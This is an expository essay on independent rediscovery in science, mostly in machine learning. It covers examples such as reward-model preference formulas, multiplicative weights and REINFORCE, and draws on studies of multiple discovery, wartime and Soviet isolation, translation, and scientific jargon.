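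Companies that train chatbots use the formula to learn what people prefer. Someone chooses between two answers to the same question, and a neural network called a *reward model* gives each answer a score, which takes the place of λ. If the preferred answer scores 1 and the other scores 0, the formula gives that preference a probability of 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31. Companies train the reward model to reduce this loss, and the chatbot then learns to produce answers with high scores.

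This was a transfer, since AI researchers took the model from statistics and used its established name. The economists' warning applies here too, because adding 100 to the scores of every answer to one question changes none of the probabilities. Comparisons between answers to the same question therefore cannot show whether a good answer to one question is better than a good answer to another. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train the chatbot without a separate reward model. Their method calculates the difference between two answers' rewards from the logarithms of the probabilities that the chatbot gives them, compared with those from an earlier version of the chatbot. Hotz and Miller's shortcut had similarly worked backward from choice probabilities thirty years earlier.

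### Weighing the advice of experts

Suppose several experts predict each day whether a share price will rise or fall, and nobody knows which of them is any good. The *multiplicative weights* rule gives every expert a weight of 1, follows the side with more total weight, and multiplies the weight of each expert who was wrong by 1 − ε. With ε = ½, every mistake halves an expert's influence:

| Day | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Weights of A, B, C | Prediction | Result |
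|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up | down | down | 1, 1, 1 | down | up |
| 2 | down | up | down | 1, ½, ½ | down | down |
| 3 | up | down | down | 1, ¼, ½ | up | up |
| 4 | down | up | up | 1, ⅛, ¼ | down | down |

The rule makes one mistake. A simple majority vote would have made three, because B and C outvote A on days 1, 3 and 4.

Arora, Hazan and Kale, in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, a survey published in 2012, prove that the number of mistakes is at most

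2(1 + ε) · m + (2 log n) / ε

where n is the number of experts and m is the number of mistakes the best one makes. Whenever the rule is wrong, experts with at least half the total weight were wrong too, so the total falls by a factor of at least 1 − ε/2. But the total can never fall below the best expert's own weight, which is (1 − ε)ᵐ. The rule therefore cannot go on making mistakes while the best expert makes few. Unlike Vapnik and Chervonenkis's theory, this argument assumes nothing about where the data come from. An opponent who knows the weights could even choose the results.

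Arora and colleagues trace the rule, or something close to it, through many fields:

| Field | What researchers found | How close it is |
|---|---|---|
| Game theory | fictitious play, early 1950s | similar idea, but each player always picks the best reply to the opponent's past moves |
| Machine learning | Littlestone's Winnow, 1987, later generalised as weighted majority | the same rule |
| Computational geometry | a method from the late 1980s | the same rule |
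| Operations research and statistical decision making | methods for repeated decisions | weighted majority and refinements of it |
| Optimisation | fast approximate linear programming, 1991 | a special case of the general rule |
| Complexity theory | a proof of Yao's XOR lemma, 1995 | a special case of the general rule |

Arora and colleagues state that researchers in operations research and statistical decision making discovered weighted majority independently. The case for independent discovery is weaker in game theory, because fictitious play is a different procedure from weighted majority. In 1995, Leonid Khachiyan and Michael Grigoriadis showed that a randomised variant of fictitious play could solve two-player games efficiently, and that variant is the multiplicative weights rule.

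Game theorists had the idea of learning from an opponent's record decades before anyone else, but machine learning researchers proved that a rule giving more weight to experts with better records does well for any sequence of results. Researchers in optimisation treated each constraint in a problem as an expert, and gave more weight to the constraints that their current solution did not satisfy. One survey of such reinventions mistakenly refers to the "perceptron learning algorithm of Minsky and Papert". Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, and Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert wrote a book about it.

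The rule is also related to the softmax. If each mistake multiplies an expert's weight by 1/e, or about 0.37, and there are two experts, one with no mistakes has 73% of the total weight and one with a single mistake has 27%.

### Policy gradients and a Soviet precedent

A policy that chooses at random can improve by gradient steps, even when nobody knows how its actions produce their rewards. The program tries an action, observes the reward R, and moves the policy's parameters in the direction

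R · (gradient of log P(a))

Actions that earn high rewards become more likely. On average, the direction of this change is the gradient of the expected reward. The adjoint method, by contrast, needs the derivatives of the system itself.

Suppose the policy has one parameter θ and picks the first of two actions with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0 both actions are equally likely, and the gradient of log P is 0.5 for the first and −0.5 for the second. If the first action earns 1 and the second earns 0, the program's estimate, the reward times this gradient, is 0.5 half the time and 0 otherwise. Its average is 0.25, which is the true gradient. Subtracting 0.5 from both rewards makes the estimate 0.25 every time. Subtracting any constant from the rewards leaves the average estimate unchanged, and a well-chosen constant reduces the noise.

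Ronald Williams, who co-wrote the 1986 *Nature* paper on backpropagation, developed the REINFORCE method for neural networks and gave the standard account of it in 1992. In the late 1980s, Peter Glynn, Reuven Rubinstein and others who simulated queues and factories used the same formula, which they called the *likelihood-ratio* or *score function* method. They wanted to know, for example, how much the average wait would change if a machine worked slightly faster. Because Williams and the simulation researchers worked on different problems, independent reinvention is plausible, but the evidence is thinner than for Rust and Ziebart.

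Reinforcement learning researchers have since cited an earlier source, "Stochastic Optimization", a 1968 article by V. M. Aleksandrov, V. I. Sysoev and V. V. Shemeneva in a Soviet journal with an English edition, *Engineering Cybernetics*. These citations are good evidence for the date and the general method, but they do not establish that the article contains everything in REINFORCE. Simulation researchers had well-developed techniques for reducing noise, including the subtraction above, which they called a control variate. Williams had backpropagation, which made the method practical for large networks.

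## How common is independent discovery, and is it a waste?

Independent discovery affects a few percent of ordinary research projects and more than a third of famous inventions, according to the best available counts. Even a long list of cases can't show how common independent discovery is, because it includes only the repetitions that someone noticed.

People also look hardest for the precursors of famous results. Suppose that a tenth of all results, famous or obscure, have a second, independent discoverer. If searchers find half of these discoverers for famous results but only one in fifty for obscure ones, the recorded repetition rates will be 5% and 0.2%, although the true rate is 10% for both. A determined search can also overcount, because someone who wants a precursor may accept a loose match, as when Schmidhuber traced Hopfield's network to Ising's magnet.

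### The early lists and Merton's claim

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. They asked whether inventions are inevitable once the necessary knowledge exists. INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist* recounts that critics attacked the list for not making clear what counts as the same idea.

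The American sociologist Robert Merton collected 264 cases and claimed in 1961 that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On this view, a discovery with one discoverer is the exception that needs explaining, and the usual explanation is that the first publication stopped everyone else. Merton argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that genius still matters, because a genius does alone what would otherwise take a considerable number of lesser scientists. He also pointed out that people, including Macaulay, Engels and Einstein, had been rediscovering the idea of multiple discovery for centuries.

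Merton's claim is hard to test because no list of cases could contradict it. If two people make a discovery, it counts as a multiple, and if only one does, it counts as a multiple that someone forestalled. Merton cited scientists' behaviour as supporting evidence. In the historian John Hedley Brooke's summary of the argument, their concern for priority shows that they expect someone else to make the same discovery soon.

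That expectation is inaccurate in at least one field. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, surveyed 822 structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. On average, they estimated a 27% chance that a rival would publish first between submission and publication, while the actual figure was about 3%.

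### Counting from a whole population

Estimating the rate of independent discovery requires a set of ideas that weren't chosen because they had been discovered more than once. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy reviews several attempts to find such a set.

In 1966 Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 mathematicians and scientists whether anyone had published their results before them. Of these, 63% said it had happened at least once in their careers, and 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. Clancy reasons that if people are on average halfway through a project, the risk for a whole project is about 2.5%. This is consistent with the 63% figure, since someone who completes 40 projects at that risk has a 64% chance of being beaten to publication at least once.

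Hill and Stein's count of duplicate discoveries in structural biology gives the best evidence of independence. Researchers deposit each finished structure in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps it hidden for two to six months until publication. If two teams deposit the same structure during that time, neither can have copied it from the other's entry. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such cases between 1999 and 2017.

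*Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine* (Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues, 2020) looked for technical words that two papers brought into the field in the same year. Clancy thinks its estimate of simultaneous innovation is too high, because one author may have written both papers. He also uses as evidence US patent disputes in which the patent office decided which of two applicants had invented something first.

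In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter (2025) started from a list of about 190 historic inventions made between 1800 and 1970. For 105 of them, he found more than one plausibly independent effort, counting failed attempts and workable designs that nobody built. For 72, at least two efforts succeeded or nearly did.

| Source | Population | What counts as a repetition | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
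| Hagstrom | current research projects, 1966 | someone else publishes first | about 2.5% |
| Hill and Stein | 67,297 structural biology projects | two teams finish before either publishes | 5% |
| Painter and colleagues | 3,488 new technical words | two papers introduce the word in one year | 5.6% |
| Patent disputes | 6.3 million US patents | two applicants claim one invention | 0.02% |
| Potter | about 190 historic inventions | two successes or near-successes | 38% |

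These figures differ partly because they cover different lengths of time. Hill and Stein's races last a few months, while Potter's inventors could be decades apart. The patent figure is low because a dispute began only if both inventors applied and claimed substantially the same thing. An inventor who searched the records first and gave up is not counted. This helps explain how Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, can conclude from surveys of important technologies that independent teams invented almost all of them at nearly the same time.

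Importance explains much of the remaining difference. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each structure would receive, using only what scientists knew before they started, such as whether the protein occurs in humans. More teams worked on the structures with higher predicted citations, and the most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. In an earlier version of their study, papers on structures with several discoverers received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others.

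Clancy concludes that independent discovery is fairly common for ideas that people know in advance will matter, and uncommon for the rest. If there is a 3% chance each year that someone else will make the same discovery, there is a 54% chance that nobody else will make it within twenty years. At 10% a year, that falls to 12%. He is most concerned about ideas whose importance becomes clear only later, because few people are looking for them.

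Potter's list gives a little evidence against that concern. It includes inventions that people recognised as important only afterwards, such as electrical induction, and the overall rate is still high. But Potter did not calculate a separate rate for those inventions, and a list of historic inventions leaves out any idea that everyone missed.

### Pickers and apples

By chance alone, two or more researchers would often discover the same idea independently. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded people, each reaching for one apple at random. The apples stand for ideas and the people for researchers. Although there is one person per apple on average, several people will reach for some apples and nobody will reach for others.

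The *Poisson distribution* gives the proportions. If an idea has μ discoverers on average, the probability of exactly k discoverers is

P(k) = e^(−μ) · μᵏ / k!

where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. With μ = 1, nobody finds 368 of the 1,000 ideas, one person finds each of another 368, and two or more people find each of the remaining 264. Of the 632 ideas that anyone finds, 264 have more than one discoverer, or about 42%.

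By coincidence, 264 is also the number of cases on Merton's list, so the two can be compared directly:

| Discoverers | Merton's cases | Chance model, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 0.6 |

The Poisson distribution fits Merton's list well at the top of the table and poorly at the bottom. In a Poisson distribution with mean μ, the number of triples divided by the number of pairs is μ/3, which gives μ = 0.85 for Merton's list. The number of quadruples divided by the number of triples is μ/4, which gives 1.33, and the next ratio gives 1.76. The last estimate rests on only six cases, but all three should be roughly equal if a single mean fitted every idea.

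In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) found the same excess of ideas with many discoverers in four collections, including Merton's and a list of 1,434 cases that the psychologist Dean Simonton spent a decade compiling. The obvious explanation is that some ideas are more attractive than others. Suppose half of all ideas have an average of 0.1 discoverers and half have 1.9, keeping the overall average at 1. Among the ideas that someone finds, about 5% of the unpopular ones and 67% of the popular ones have a second discoverer. Overall, 60% of the ideas found have more than one discoverer, compared with 42% if all ideas were equally attractive.

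In the model, one discovery also has no effect on the next, but a researcher who hears that someone else has solved a problem usually stops working on it. The number of repetitions therefore depends on how fast news travels as well as on the ideas. The model also leaves out timing, although an idea may be impossible to discover until someone builds the right instrument or proves an earlier theorem. Nobody can check the largest prediction, the 368 ideas that no one ever finds. The figure of 42% shows that multiples need no special explanation, but it is not an estimate of how common they are.

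### What citation data can miss

Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable, but their evidence does not establish this. They built their own collection of multiples by looking for papers that had displaced their most-cited reference, meaning that later authors tend to cite the new paper without the old one. If several papers displaced the same reference, Li and colleagues counted them as multiples. One of their examples is the double helix, which they say Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed independently of James Watson and Francis Crick, although Watson and Crick had used Franklin's data.

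The measure can also miss real simultaneous discoveries. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) shows that the score can drop sharply when one of two simultaneous papers cites the other. Peter Higgs's 1964 paper on why particles have mass would have scored 0.28, but it scored −0.27 because he cited François Englert and Robert Brout, who had independently reached the same idea. Li and colleagues kept only papers that scored above 0.2, so a score of −0.27 would exclude a paper.

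Kim and colleagues instead paired physics papers from the same year that later researchers had used in the most similar ways, which produced 18,417 candidate pairs. They checked the 80 papers with more than 300 citations and found that 34 were independent simultaneous discoveries, while 30 were one team's results spread over several papers. Michaël Bikard's method, which identifies papers that later authors cite side by side, found 10,927 pairs in the medical database PubMed. It can detect a pair only if both papers have at least five citations and other authors often cite them together.

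These methods work best when two papers appear close together in the same field and share the credit, so they would miss most cases like Linnainmaa's backpropagation, where hardly anyone cited the earlier paper. They can also miss cases where the same idea is discovered in two different fields. In 2000 the geneticists Jonathan Pritchard, Matthew Stephens and Peter Donnelly published a model that treats each person's genes as a mixture from several ancestral populations. In 2003 David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan published *latent Dirichlet allocation*, which treats each document as a mixture of topics. The mathematics is nearly the same, and *All roads lead to Rome* (2024) treats the two models as independent discoveries. Li and colleagues list a paper on classifying text as the 2003 article's most-cited reference. A geneticist had no reason to cite that paper, so Li and colleagues'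 method would not match the two models.

### What duplication costs and what it buys

The most obvious waste is the second team's time. But Hill and Stein's results suggest that scientists still see some value in the second team's work, since a paper that loses a race receives 21% fewer citations than the winner, or 44% of the pair's total. Teams that learn of a rival earlier can also change course. Teams that had begun experiments but not yet deposited a structure when they learned of a rival took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams beaten at the last moment. They tended to add more structures and more analysis of what the protein does, and some used the winner's structure to work out their own.

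Researchers can start from earlier work only if they have heard of it. Griewank, for example, did not know of Linnainmaa's thesis when he found the reverse mode.

Competition also encourages teams to rush. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found that the most promising structures attracted the most competition, took the least time and had the lowest quality. It estimates the cost of bringing those structures up to standard at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. This problem does not apply to most rediscoveries in machine learning, because someone who unknowingly reinvents a forgotten method is not racing anybody.

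Merton thought that policymakers were too quick to call duplication wasteful. Discoveries are recorded, but nobody knows how many other people tried and failed. Suppose each team working on a hard problem has a 30% chance of solving it within five years. The chance that at least one team succeeds is then 66% with three teams and 97% with ten. If three teams succeed, two look unnecessary afterwards, but a funder could not have known which two. The tenth team adds only about one percentage point, so there is a sensible limit to the number of teams. Merton called this limit the "functionally optimum amount of redundancy" and admitted that he did not know how to calculate it.

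He also argued that a discovery may have to be made more than once before anyone notices it. Backpropagation fits this argument, since neural network researchers took it up from Rumelhart's group and not Linnainmaa, although a citation to Linnainmaa's thesis might have brought the idea to them sooner.

Independent confirmation is worth more for some results than for others. If a second team finds the same protein structure, an error is less likely, though Merton conceded that scientists have sometimes reached the same mistake independently. A second proof of a theorem adds less certainty, because anyone can check the first, but it may still add understanding. Rust and Ziebart reached the same choice formula from different assumptions, which showed that no one could tell from behaviour alone which assumptions were right. Separate inventors may also find different uses for an idea, as the geneticists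 and computer scientists did with their mixture model.

### When isolation might help

Merton's argument for several teams assumes that their chances of success are independent. The 97% chance that at least one of the ten teams in the example succeeds depends on this. If they all read the same discouraging result and drop the same method, ten teams are little more likely to succeed than one.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this problem with computer simulations in 2007 and 2010, building on a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. In the simplest version, scientists choose between an established method that they know succeeds half the time and a new one that may be better or worse. Each scientist uses whichever method looks better, shares the results with certain colleagues, and updates their estimate of the probability that the new method is better. Nobody tests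 a method just to learn about it, so if everyone comes to prefer the established one, nobody produces any more evidence about the new one.

An example shows why connections between scientists can do harm. Suppose a new method succeeds 60% of the time, but the scientists know only that its rate is either 60% or 40%. Two of them each think there is a 60% chance that the new method is the better one, and each tries it ten times. One succeeds three times and the other six.

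If they share their results, both see nine successes in twenty trials. Under Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, their confidence in the new method falls from 60% to 40%, and both give it up. If they don't share, the first scientist's confidence falls to 23% but the second's rises to 77%, so the second continues. Before the trials, the chance that both would give up after one round was about 13% if they shared results and under 3% if they didn't.

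Zollman found the same trade-off in larger groups. A community in which everyone sees every result agrees faster, but it settles on the worse method more often than one in which each scientist hears from only a few neighbours. He called the benefit *transient diversity*, meaning that different scientists pursue different methods long enough to test them properly before the community agrees.

In 2017 Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed that sparse communication has an advantage only in a small range of settings, where the problem is hard, with few scientists, few trials and little difference between the methods. In the example above, if each scientist runs 100 trials instead of ten, the chance that both give up is about 0.2% if they share and 0.03% if they do not, so isolation gains almost nothing. The model shows that too much communication can do harm, but not that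 it usually does, because nobody knows which settings resemble a real field.

Zollman found that even a fully connected community can keep a variety of methods if its scientists start with strong opinions, because they persist through a few bad results. If those scientists also communicate poorly, however, the community could take a very long time to agree.

Some evidence suggests that separation produces variety. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and the share of citations to enemy work fell by 85%. The titles of papers on the two sides grew steadily less similar, which suggests that scientists turned to different subjects instead of duplicating one another. This variety can be useful once contact resumes. In 1990 the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis reported that he had asked a Soviet colleague about a problem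 he had been unable to solve for twenty years, and learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems.

This supports Zollman's idea only in part. In his model, the better method wins because news eventually reaches everyone through neighbours of neighbours. A community gains little from variety if nobody compares the results. Zyablov and Pinsker continued to study Gallager's codes in Moscow, but the revival in the 1990s did not begin with their work.

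### How long was the delay?

Only part of the delay between a method's first publication and its wide use can be due to ignorance of the method. Julius Lilienfeld patented an idea for a transistor in 1926, about two decades before Bell Labs built one. Potter thinks nobody could have made Lilienfeld's version work with the materials of the time, so better communication would not have produced transistors in 1926.

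A fairer estimate of the delay caused by ignorance starts from the date when the last thing the method required became available. Suppose an engineer publishes a method in 1963, computers become fast enough for it in 1985, and people take it up in 1995. The gap is 32 years, but ignorance can account for at most ten of them. It may account for fewer, because people who know of a method can still have good reasons not to use it.

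The middle date, when computers became fast enough, is usually the hardest to establish. If computers doubled in speed every two years, a training run that took a day in 1986 would have taken about 256 days in 1970, when Linnainmaa wrote his thesis, which rules out a large network. But Hinton's first test of backpropagation used a network small enough for a computer of 1970. An early success on that scale might have persuaded people to collect more data and build faster machines, so the middle date partly depends on who knew about the method.

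Sometimes an invention took decades even after everything it required was available. The scientific and technical ingredients of the maser, a forerunner of the laser, had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes put them together, according to Potter, quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily. A historian can identify such a delay afterwards, but cannot say how much sooner someone else would have had the idea.

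Clancy's annual rates are another way to estimate a delay. If a lost result has a 3% chance of rediscovery each year, the average wait is 33 years, and at 10% it is ten years. These averages assume that the chance stays constant. For double descent it clearly did not, since several groups found it within about two years once very large networks had become common.

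## Why did results fail to cross between fields and countries?

Most of the results that machine learning researchers reinvented were already in print, often in English. Historical studies give strong evidence that scientists miss new work when a war or a government cuts them off from foreign journals and colleagues. But Americans also seem to have left much translated Soviet work unread. Studies of jargon suggest that unfamiliar words keep outsiders away, though they cannot prove it. Individual cases support the view that people overlooked methods that served another purpose or contradicted their beliefs, but no measurements do. Researchers may also neglect outside results because nobody rewards them for bringing those results into their own field, but this is still a conjecture.

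### Six explanations

Each explanation predicts which results should have travelled, so the historical cases can count for or against it.

| Explanation | Prediction | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody could obtain or read the work | Translated work spreads sooner | Kozinets's widest-gap algorithm, in an untranslated Leningrad volume | Polyak's momentum method, in English the year it appeared |
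| Searchers used different words | Work under a shared name spreads sooner | The economists' "structural estimation", a phrase few AI researchers would search for | Kernels, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis did not use although a neighbouring laboratory published on them |
| Readers saw the work but did not recognise it | Experts meet a method and pass over it | Larry Ho, who co-wrote a control textbook and doubted Werbos's method | Viterbi's decoder, which Omura recognised as dynamic programming within about a year |
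| The work contradicted a technical belief | It spreads once the belief changes | Smooth units, which Minsky thought biologists had ruled out | Kalman's inverse problem, which contradicted nothing economists believed |
| Computers were too slow | It spreads soon after computers catch up | Gallager's codes in the 1960s | Gallager's codes in the 1980s |
| Nobody gained by importing the work | Importers go unrewarded | Double descent, which became famous only when rediscovered | Hotz and Miller's shortcut, which became the basis of an AI paper in 2017 |

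A result had to get past several obstacles to cross between fields or countries, so a single counterexample does not refute an explanation. Someone had to find the result, obtain it, recognise its use, believe it, have a computer that could run it and think it worth the time. If each of these six steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, a result would cross only 26% of the time. Removing one obstacle completely, for example by translating every paper, would raise that to 33%.

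Slow computers explain only part of the delay for Gallager's codes. Hardware can also affect research less directly, by making some ideas look more promising than others. Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog point out that Rosenblatt built his perceptron as a physical machine because special-purpose hardware was more efficient at the time. They suggest that neural network researchers might have faced different problems and used different methods if that had remained true. In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available machines, whatever its other merits.

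Failures to recognise a connection are much harder to document, since people seldom leave a record of what they didn't notice. Forney's admission that he took a while to recognise the Viterbi algorithm in his own modem routine is unusually good evidence, because people have little reason to invent stories about their own slowness. The story about Ho is weaker evidence because it comes from Werbos, who had an interest in showing that his method was new to control theorists.

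Beliefs about neurons and local minima clearly influenced some researchers, and backpropagation spread soon after experiments weakened those beliefs. But not everyone shared them, as Rosenblatt's continuous units show.

Most of this evidence comes from the people involved. Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog reviewed more than forty works on the history of machine learning and found that practitioners had written many of them from their own experience and gave too much attention to events they took part in. An inventor who missed earlier work may also prefer an explanation that excuses the oversight. Citation studies avoid this problem, but a citation is only indirect evidence of what someone knew.

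### When foreign journals stopped arriving

The First World War is the clearest test of how access affects the spread of results, because it interrupted access suddenly and for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) uses papers from 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930 and lists of the world's university scientists. During the war, journals from enemy countries arrived late, and international conferences stopped or admitted scientists from only one side. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted colleagues from Germany and its former allies.

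The 85% fall in citations to enemy research is better explained by ignorance of that research than by hostility. Iaria and colleagues looked at citations to papers from before the war, which scientists on both sides had been able to read. Someone who refused to cite Germans should have stopped citing their older papers too, but those citations did not fall disproportionately. Hostility is still possible, since a hostile chemist might have felt obliged to cite a classic.

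Iaria and colleagues then measured how the interruption affected research. They compared scientists who had relied on the other side's best work, such as American biochemists, with scientists who had relied on work from home, such as American biologists. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about 30% compared with the biologists'. Scientists who had depended on the most-cited 1% of papers lost at least twice as much as those who had depended on the top 3%. In absolute terms, the more productive half of scientists lost 5 to 15 times as much output as the less productive half.

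Iaria and colleagues checked whether the war had harmed the two groups differently for other reasons. They collected more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who relied on foreign research had not died at a higher rate. The results also held when they left out chemists, who had done the most work on weapons.

These losses weaken the case that isolation produces useful variety. Paper titles from the two sides became less similar, as Zollman's argument would suggest. But the scientists who had relied most on enemy research also produced less work that earned a Nobel nomination, and introduced fewer new technical words that later appeared in American patents.

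The study shows that losing access to recent papers for a few years can do serious damage. In most of the machine learning cases, however, researchers missed papers that had been available in libraries for ten years or more.

### Translated but unread

The Soviet government restricted scientific contact for most of its history. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) describes how the authorities opened letters from abroad, approved the full text of conference talks and decided who could publish. In 1936 the newspaper *Pravda* accused the mathematician Nikolai Luzin of saving his main results for foreign journals. Soviet mathematicians then began publishing almost entirely in Russian. Boris Polyak, the inventor of the momentum method, recalled that the KGB summoned Yakov Tsypkin in the late 1940s and investigated him at length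 because an American reader had written to him about one of his papers.

Polyak called 1955 to 1970 the least oppressive period, and much of the Moscow work on learning dates from those years. By then, the US National Science Foundation, scientific societies and private companies were already translating Soviet journals into English, work that had begun as early as 1949.

People did not always read the translations. In January 1962 NASA announced that its satellite Explorer XII had discovered a radiation belt with an unexpected boundary 40,000 miles from Earth. Soviet rockets had detected the same belt in 1959, and two translated journals had reported it in 1960 and 1961.

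Citations suggest that results often failed to cross between countries. American mathematicians published only about three times as many papers as Soviet mathematicians did, yet they overwhelmingly cited other Americans. After 1990 the Soviet share of their citations roughly tripled. Some of that increase could reflect new Soviet research, so Borjas and Doran also looked at citations to papers published before 1990. The Soviet share of American citations to those papers rose to 40% above its earlier trend.

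After 1990, Americans may have found Soviet papers easier to get, or they may have met people who could tell them which ones to read. *Immigration & Ideas* (Ganguli, 2012) helps separate these explanations by comparing Russian scientists who moved to the United States with similar scientists who did not. It matches the two groups' papers from 1980 to 1990 on characteristics that include how often Americans had cited them before the move. It excludes citations by the migrants themselves and by anyone writing with a Russian co-author.

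After a scientist moved, American citations to that scientist's earlier papers rose compared with the matching papers. The effect was small and lasted only a few years. It was weaker in mathematics and physics, the fields closest to machine learning, than in chemistry and the life sciences.

Ganguli (2014), in *Does Immigration Help Diffuse Knowledge?*, adds that migration helped most with papers that were already influential and papers that Americans could already read in translated or international journals. A readable text and a person who could explain it therefore seem to have worked best together. If access had been the main obstacle, one would expect migrants to have helped most with papers that Americans could not get. Alternatively, Americans may have learned from the inaccessible papers in conversation but had nothing they could easily cite.

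The two studies disagree about how accessible Soviet work was. According to Ganguli, American scientists could not readily get the full text of Soviet papers, especially in English, and typically knew what kind of research Soviet scientists were doing but not the details. Borjas and Doran put more weight on translations that nobody read. Their account better fits the main Soviet papers on machine learning, because the journals had English editions at the time. But researchers still needed a library that held the translated journals.

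The strongest argument that language was a barrier comes from books. Borjas and Doran quote a 1957 assessment that the best Russian authors reserved some of their best work for books, and few of those books reached English readers. Aizerman's group and Vapnik and Chervonenkis both wrote books that never did. *Book Translations as Idea Flows* (Abramitzky and Sin, 2014) studied 800,000 translations and found that when communism collapsed in Eastern Europe, translations from Western languages into those of communist countries quadrupled, while translations between communist countries' languages fell by two thirds. This is good evidence that the old governments had held back Western books, but it is weaker evidence about why Western readers missed Soviet ones.

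American statisticians also had some reason not to read Soviet journals. Between 1984 and 1989, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics. A statistician who ignored Soviet journals would usually have missed little, but could have missed the work of Vapnik and Chervonenkis.

### Does anyone gain by importing a result?

Searching another field's papers takes time and may find nothing. Suppose one paper in a thousand from another field would help a researcher, and each paper takes five minutes to check. Finding a useful one would take about 83 hours on average. If the researcher could work out the result in a 40-hour week, reinventing it would be quicker.

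The arrival of Soviet mathematicians in America gives some indirect evidence about rewards. Borjas and Doran identified 336 who moved there after the Soviet Union collapsed, and compared American mathematicians who had worked on the same subjects with those who had not. They estimated that an American mathematician whose interests fully matched the Soviet programme published 0.13 fewer papers a year than one whose interests were unrelated to it. Over the 17 years from 1992 to 2008, that amounts to 2.2 fewer papers. The average American mathematician published 6.8 in that period.

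The Americans best placed to use the new ideas published less after the immigrants arrived. Borjas and Doran attribute this to competition for limited jobs and attention. In *How High-Skill Immigration Affects Science*, they find little evidence that the scientists already there became more productive.

This weakens the assumption that access to new ideas always benefits the people who receive them. But it does not establish that importing a result is a poor career choice, because the Americans had to compete with the people who brought the ideas. An AI researcher who borrows a method from economics does not usually compete with economists for a job. A better test would compare the careers of researchers who import results with those of researchers who reinvent them.

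### Measuring the barrier of jargon

Vilhena, Foster and colleagues (2014), in *Finding Cultural Holes*, measured how well the language of one field works in another, using the full text of papers in JSTOR, an archive of academic journals. They drew on information theory, in which common phrases get short codes and rare phrases get long ones. *Delineating Knowledge Domains in the Scientific Literature Using Visual Information* (2019) illustrates the idea with a writer and a reader who have different codebooks, each suited to the phrases common in their own field.

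In the best codebook, a phrase with frequency p has a code of −log₂ p bits. The measure of efficiency is

efficiency = average code length in the writer's codebook / average code length in the reader's codebook

where both averages use the writer's phrases. Suppose the writer's field uses two phrases equally often. Each has a frequency of 1/2, so each needs one bit. In the reader's field, the first phrase also has a frequency of 1/2, but the second has a frequency of only 1/8 and needs three bits. The average in the reader's codebook is (1 + 3)/2 = 2 bits, so the efficiency is 1/2. If both fields used the phrases equally often, it would be 1.

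Vilhena and colleagues found that communication between fields becomes less efficient as the fields get farther apart in the citation network, and that efficiency falls faster for some fields than for others. For example, jargon divides the ecological sciences into many separate groups, while the social sciences are fairly well integrated.

This method cannot detect a word that both fields use with different meanings. Lucy, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Words as Gatekeepers*, dealt with that problem in a study of 12 million abstracts from 2000 to 2019, covering 293 subfields. They gave each word a score for how specific it is to a field:

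score = log( P(word in the field) / P(word overall) ) / −log P(word and field together)

A score of 1 means a perfect association and 0 means none. Suppose a word makes up 1 in 1,000 words in a field but 1 in 10,000 overall, and the field accounts for 1% of all text. The joint probability of the word and field is 0.001 · 0.01 = 0.00001. With logarithms to base 10, the score is log 10 / −log 0.00001 = 1/5, or 0.2.

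Lucy and colleagues then used a language model to sort the uses of common words into separate meanings, and scored each meaning in the same way. "Kernel" had one meaning typical of operating systems research (the central part of the software) and another typical of agronomy (a grain). Machine learning uses the word in a different sense from both. "Bias" had different specialised meanings in statistics, electronics, psychology and climate research.

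Lucy and colleagues found that papers with more jargon had less influence on other fields in nearly every case. In some fields these papers received more total citations, and in others fewer. *Personalized Jargon Identification for Enhanced Interdisciplinary Communication* (2023) cites an earlier study by Martínez and Mammola, which found that papers with more jargon generally receive fewer citations. The study by Lucy and colleagues, which was broader, suggests that this is not true of every field.

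Narrow topics, rather than jargon, may keep outsiders away. A paper on a narrow technical question needs more specialised words than a paper on a broad one, and it would interest fewer outsiders even if it were in plain English.

These measures also miss some of the problems in the machine learning cases. "Peaking" is an ordinary word, so someone searching for "double descent" could miss an article about it even if the article scored low for jargon. A control theorist's "control law" and an AI researcher's "policy" can also refer to the same thing. Vilhena and colleagues' method would count this difference as distance between the fields, but it cannot distinguish two names for one idea from two separate ideas. Someone has to compare the definitions or the mathematics to do that.

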